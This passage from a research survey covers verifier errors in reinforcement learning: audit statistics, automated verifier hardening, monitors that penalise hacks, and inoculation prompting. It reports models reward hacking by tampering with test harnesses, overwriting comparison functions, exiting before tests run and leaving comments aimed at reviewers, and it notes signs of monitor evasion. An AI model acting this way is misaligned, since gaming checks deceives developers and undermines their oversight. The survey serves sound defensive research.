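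Ray also ran 100 arithmetic responses, 40 of them correct, through two existing checkers. Both accepted all 40 correct responses. A popular library called math-verify also accepted ten wrong ones, all of which contained the right number but didn't give it as the final answer. A checker built on the algebra package SymPy rejected all ten, so acceptance fell from 50% to 40%. This fall came entirely from removing false positives, although Ray treats it as an example of the downside of strictness. The rise in the number of responses the checker couldn't parse, from 10 to 24, is a better sign of a possible downside. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the result is no evidence that it can recognise a wrong call.

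A simple search that received only the verifier's rewards always found an exploit in the arithmetic and tool-call verifiers within four attempts. This is weak evidence of how soon a language model would find one, because the search drew from a fixed pool of response templates and Ray did not train a language model. Fuzzing identifies errors, but a developer has to sample the model's outputs to learn how often those errors matter.

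### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a developer samples 300 wrong responses from the model and the verifier rejects them all. If the false-positive rate were $\rho^+$, the chance of this result would be $(1-\rho^+)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $\rho^+$ is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ wrong responses, the limit is

$$\rho^+ < 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

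A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 wrong responses. If one of the 300 passes, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Only wrong responses count towards $n$. If 200 of the 300 sampled responses are correct, the audit has tested 100 wrong ones and the limit is 3%. The developer also needs a way to tell which responses are wrong, and if that check misses some false positives, the true limit is higher.

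Even a false positive rate of 1% can be too high on hard tasks, where correct responses are so rare that false positives can make up much of the rewarded responses. For such tasks, it is more useful to sample accepted responses. If a sample of 300 contains no incorrect responses, then fewer than about 1% of rewarded responses are wrong.

The limit holds only for responses like those in the sample. Three hundred responses to ten tasks are little evidence of how the verifier will do on an eleventh task. Responses from the untrained model are also a poor guide to what it will write after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, as Egashira and colleagues' "python" loophole showed. A fuzzing run that finds no errors gives no limit of this kind, because the developer chose the responses instead of sampling them from the model. A developer therefore needs fuzzing to look for rare errors and random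 samples to estimate error rates.

### Ranking the errors

Fuzzing may expose more errors than a developer has time to fix. Errors that can be exploited on many tasks usually deserve attention first, as Li and colleagues' patching experiment suggested, provided the model can produce the trigger. Repairing a few test suites can also remove many false positives. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang's audit of 16 programs per task identified 18 especially leaky test suites, and repairing them removed about half of the false positives that training was predicted to reward based on the audit.

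How often a model tries a shortcut is a poor guide to how much it gains. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, analyses one model's runs on software tasks. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs. When it used certain shortcuts, the results were as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
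| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Retrieving the solution was among the rarest behaviours and had the highest pass rate. Searching the history probably didn't help because the team had already deleted every change made after the date of the pull request that proposed the official fix. The pass rates may understate how much the shortcuts help, since a model is likely to try them more on tasks it can't solve. Comparing runs with and without the shortcut on the same task would be fairer.

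### Closing a loophole and attacking again

A repaired verifier can still contain the loophole, or it can reject correct work, as most of the new tests in Rajan's repair loop did. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, built an automatic procedure that tests for both problems. It first copies only the agent's expected output files into a fresh environment and runs the verifier there, so that the agent can't edit the tests.

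A "hacker" model then reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model writes a patch. The procedure keeps the patch only if known correct solutions still pass, a model with no hints can still solve the task, and a reviewing model finds that the patch preserves the task. The hacker then attacks the patched verifier, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds.

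The researchers used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands. They then told stronger models to hack the results. Claude Opus 5 did as follows:

| State of the verifier | Normal attempts that pass | Successful attacks, code hidden | Successful attacks, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
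| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and one repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Separate environment and up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| The same, without validating patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The single repair, which drew on up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance, did worse than repeated rounds. One task shows why. The hacker replaced a library's comparison function with one that never reports a mismatch, so the fixer wrote its own. The hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the test code. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases or ended the program before the tests had run. Each repair exposed a weakness that could not have been seen while an easier attack still worked. In a separate test, Opus 5 beat the single-repair version in all three attempts and the final version in none.

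The bottom row of the table shows why the validation is necessary. Without it, the verifier blocked more attacks but also rejected many more normal attempts. One patch accepted all 11 known solutions, so replaying them could not have revealed that it would have rejected a new solution that needed an extra file. The problem was found through the attempt by a model with no hints.

These are large improvements, but a 12.1% success rate is still very high for a training reward, where even an exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses can spread. The attackers had instructions to hack, which a model in training normally doesn't have, and Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the hardened verifiers in reinforcement learning. They also report that 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally hack, across three benchmarks, withstood three new attempts with the code hidden. Three attempts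 is a weak test, because an attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

Repeated repair can also overfit the verifier to the tasks used to test it. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, guards against this when it improves its own instructions. It tests each proposed edit on separate validation tasks and keeps the edit only if it improves agreement with the official verdicts on those tasks. Only four of 32 rounds produced an edit that was kept.

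Language-model judges are harder to repair than code, because a developer can't delete the faulty rule. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) in which researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject short strings that had fooled it. Across ten training runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. On two datasets, the hardened judge also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when the researchers searched for new strings, hardened judges accepted wrong answers containing them 8.75% to 31% of the time. The researchers also found that a judge hardened on more varied examples resisted new strings better.

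The hardened judge was good enough for those runs, even though a deliberate search could still find strings that fool such judges. A longer run, or a model that explores more, might also find them. Repairing the verifier also doesn't change what a model has already learned, which is why Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint when it found that Claude Mythos Preview had been exploiting its rewards.

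### What the training record cannot reveal

After repairing a verifier, a developer still has to check what training rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the ordinary records of a run are not enough for this check. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of responses, and a share $q$ of those accepted are wrong, the model's true accuracy is $p(1-q)$.

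Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The average reward has gone up by 10 points, but accuracy has gone down from 40% to 36%. In general, accuracy falls while reward rises whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p} > 0$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong responses make up more of those accepted, and the right side is the accuracy gained as more responses pass.

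The developer can see $p$ but not $q$. Two versions of a run can produce the same verdicts even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The updates, rewards and model outputs then have the same distribution in both versions. An alarm that uses only these records must go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. For the same reason, no automatic correction that uses only these records can guarantee to reduce wrong responses without also reducing correct ones. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't remove either limit.

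The proof shows that reward curves and other statistics alone can't establish that a model isn't hacking, because it allows any combination of correct and wrong answers among the accepted responses. Reading the outputs can still reveal hacking. Someone who knows what a task was for can see that a program overwrites the tests and recognize that it is wrong. The Anthropic staff who noticed comments addressed to "the reviewer" had this kind of knowledge.

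Moya and colleagues therefore audit some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct. They calculate a change to the model's parameters that would make the errors they found less likely, then remove the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Because the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability that the remaining change takes from wrong accepted responses goes to correct ones.

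The researchers tested the correction on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right but the beginning was wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

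Auditing a quarter was enough partly because the task had one obvious trick, which the model already used often before reinforcement learning began. Random audits would rarely catch a rare exploit, and the theory requires the audited errors to be representative of the rest. The correction also needs accurate labels. If the verifier accepted half of the 5.3 million responses in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, auditing a quarter of those would take about 660,000 checks. A slower program could do that many, but people hardly could. Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which occasionally used a perfect verifier for a training step, suggest that fewer checks can be enough when the trigger doesn't replace correct work.

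Using a stronger check only to measure the problem takes fewer resources than using it to correct the problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring outputs with the training verifier and again with several verifiers that the model has never trained against. A model that has only learned to satisfy its training verifier should score well with that verifier and badly with the others. This works only if the other verifiers don't share the training verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a model trained against a reasoning judge learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to give the true score.

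### Penalising hacks during training

Sometimes a developer can't close a loophole but can detect when a model uses it. In one benchmark of responses to this problem, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose prompt named the function that would run the tests. The model could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. At first it hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time, but in every unprotected run it found the loophole within about 100 steps. The trained models hacked about 79% of the time.

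The researchers then used monitors to flag hacks and either penalised the flagged responses or left them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, both methods kept hacking below 1%, and the models solved at least as many problems as models trained without the loophole. Penalising responses worked better than leaving them out, even with less accurate monitors, but it made false alarms more harmful to the model's programming.

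A monitor can catch most hacks and still leave hacking profitable. In this benchmark, a response earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing, and the penalty was also 3. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, a hack earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest failure earned 0.5, so training could still favour the hack. If we ignore false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 to reverse this. In one of the three runs with a 90% accurate monitor, the model did start hacking.

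A monitor is also a scorer that makes errors. In the runs where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the model's responses grew longer, which made its hacks harder for a language-model judge to spot. There were too few such runs to be sure that the model was learning to evade the monitor, but Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw something similar when they penalised a model for reasoning about hacks.

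### Changing the instructions instead of the verifier

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that an exploit is acceptable, leaves the loophole open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the technique ties the unwanted behaviour to an unusual prompt, so the behaviour shouldn't appear under ordinary prompts. The technique is an example of Mallen and Shlegeris's second option, changing the instructions to match what the reward favours.

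Repair and inoculation both close the reward gap between a model that exploits the verifier and one that pursues the intended goal. A repair makes the verifier reject the exploit, which lowers the exploiting model's reward. With inoculation, the verifier accepts as much wrong work as before, but a model that tries to do what its developers asked can now use the exploit too, so its reward rises to match. The training reward then no longer favours a model that ignores its developers' wishes, though the model still doesn't learn to do the original task from it.

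Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code, where a model can rewrite the test for an arithmetic puzzle. They added a note to the training prompt explaining the loophole and how to use it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked almost 100% of the time during training, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the note.

Other results are more mixed. In the benchmark with the replaceable test function, some inoculated models rarely hacked afterwards, while others hacked nearly all the time. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial. It also cites work that attributes some of the effect to training with a fixed prompt that is later removed, whatever the prompt says.

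Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the same paper. It makes most sense as a precaution against loopholes that developers haven't found, because it may limit the spread of a bad habit even if the reward is wrong. Closing a known loophole also makes the model learn the task.

### Whether any fixed verifier can last

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no repair to a verifier is final. A verifier measures only an approximation of what people want, and people often can't say exactly what they want until they see a case that violates it. Training pushes a model towards whatever the verifier rewards, and a more capable model finds more cases where the approximation differs from what people want. The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve, so developers must keep improving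 the verifier along with the model.

The report also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it does a given job. The theorem supports the report's conclusion less than it seems to, because a verifier doesn't have to judge every program. It can reject any program that comes without a proof. A proof checker works this way, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how capable the model is. If the formal statement is right and the software has no exploitable bugs, a fixed proof checker can stay reliable as models improve. The report's argument is much stronger for tasks such as building a website, where nobody can write down everything that matters.

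The same report contains one of the best examples of a successful fix. The team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored how the model reached its solutions. Across three software benchmarks, the share of tasks the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In Thaman's benchmark of natural shortcuts, according to Gupta and Joshi, hardening the environments cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. These figures count only the hacks that the researchers could recognise, but they are good evidence that developers can sharply reduce known forms of exploitation without making the model less useful.

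These results don't refute the Qwen team's claim, because each concerns the models of its time. There is less evidence about what happens when the model improves and the verifier doesn't. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model verifier, working without reference answers, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That test was done outside reinforcement learning, and a verifier with a reference answer may lose less accuracy. They also found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

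Some developers already treat repair as continuous work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model that had learned to look up published fixes for software bugs, describes preparing the training environments, screening them with deliberate attacks and auditing throughout training. The model's gain from a loophole then depends on how long the loophole stays open after the model finds it. In the benchmark with the replaceable test function, hacking rose from almost nothing to being more common than correct solutions in about 100 steps, so an audit at the end of the run would have come too late.
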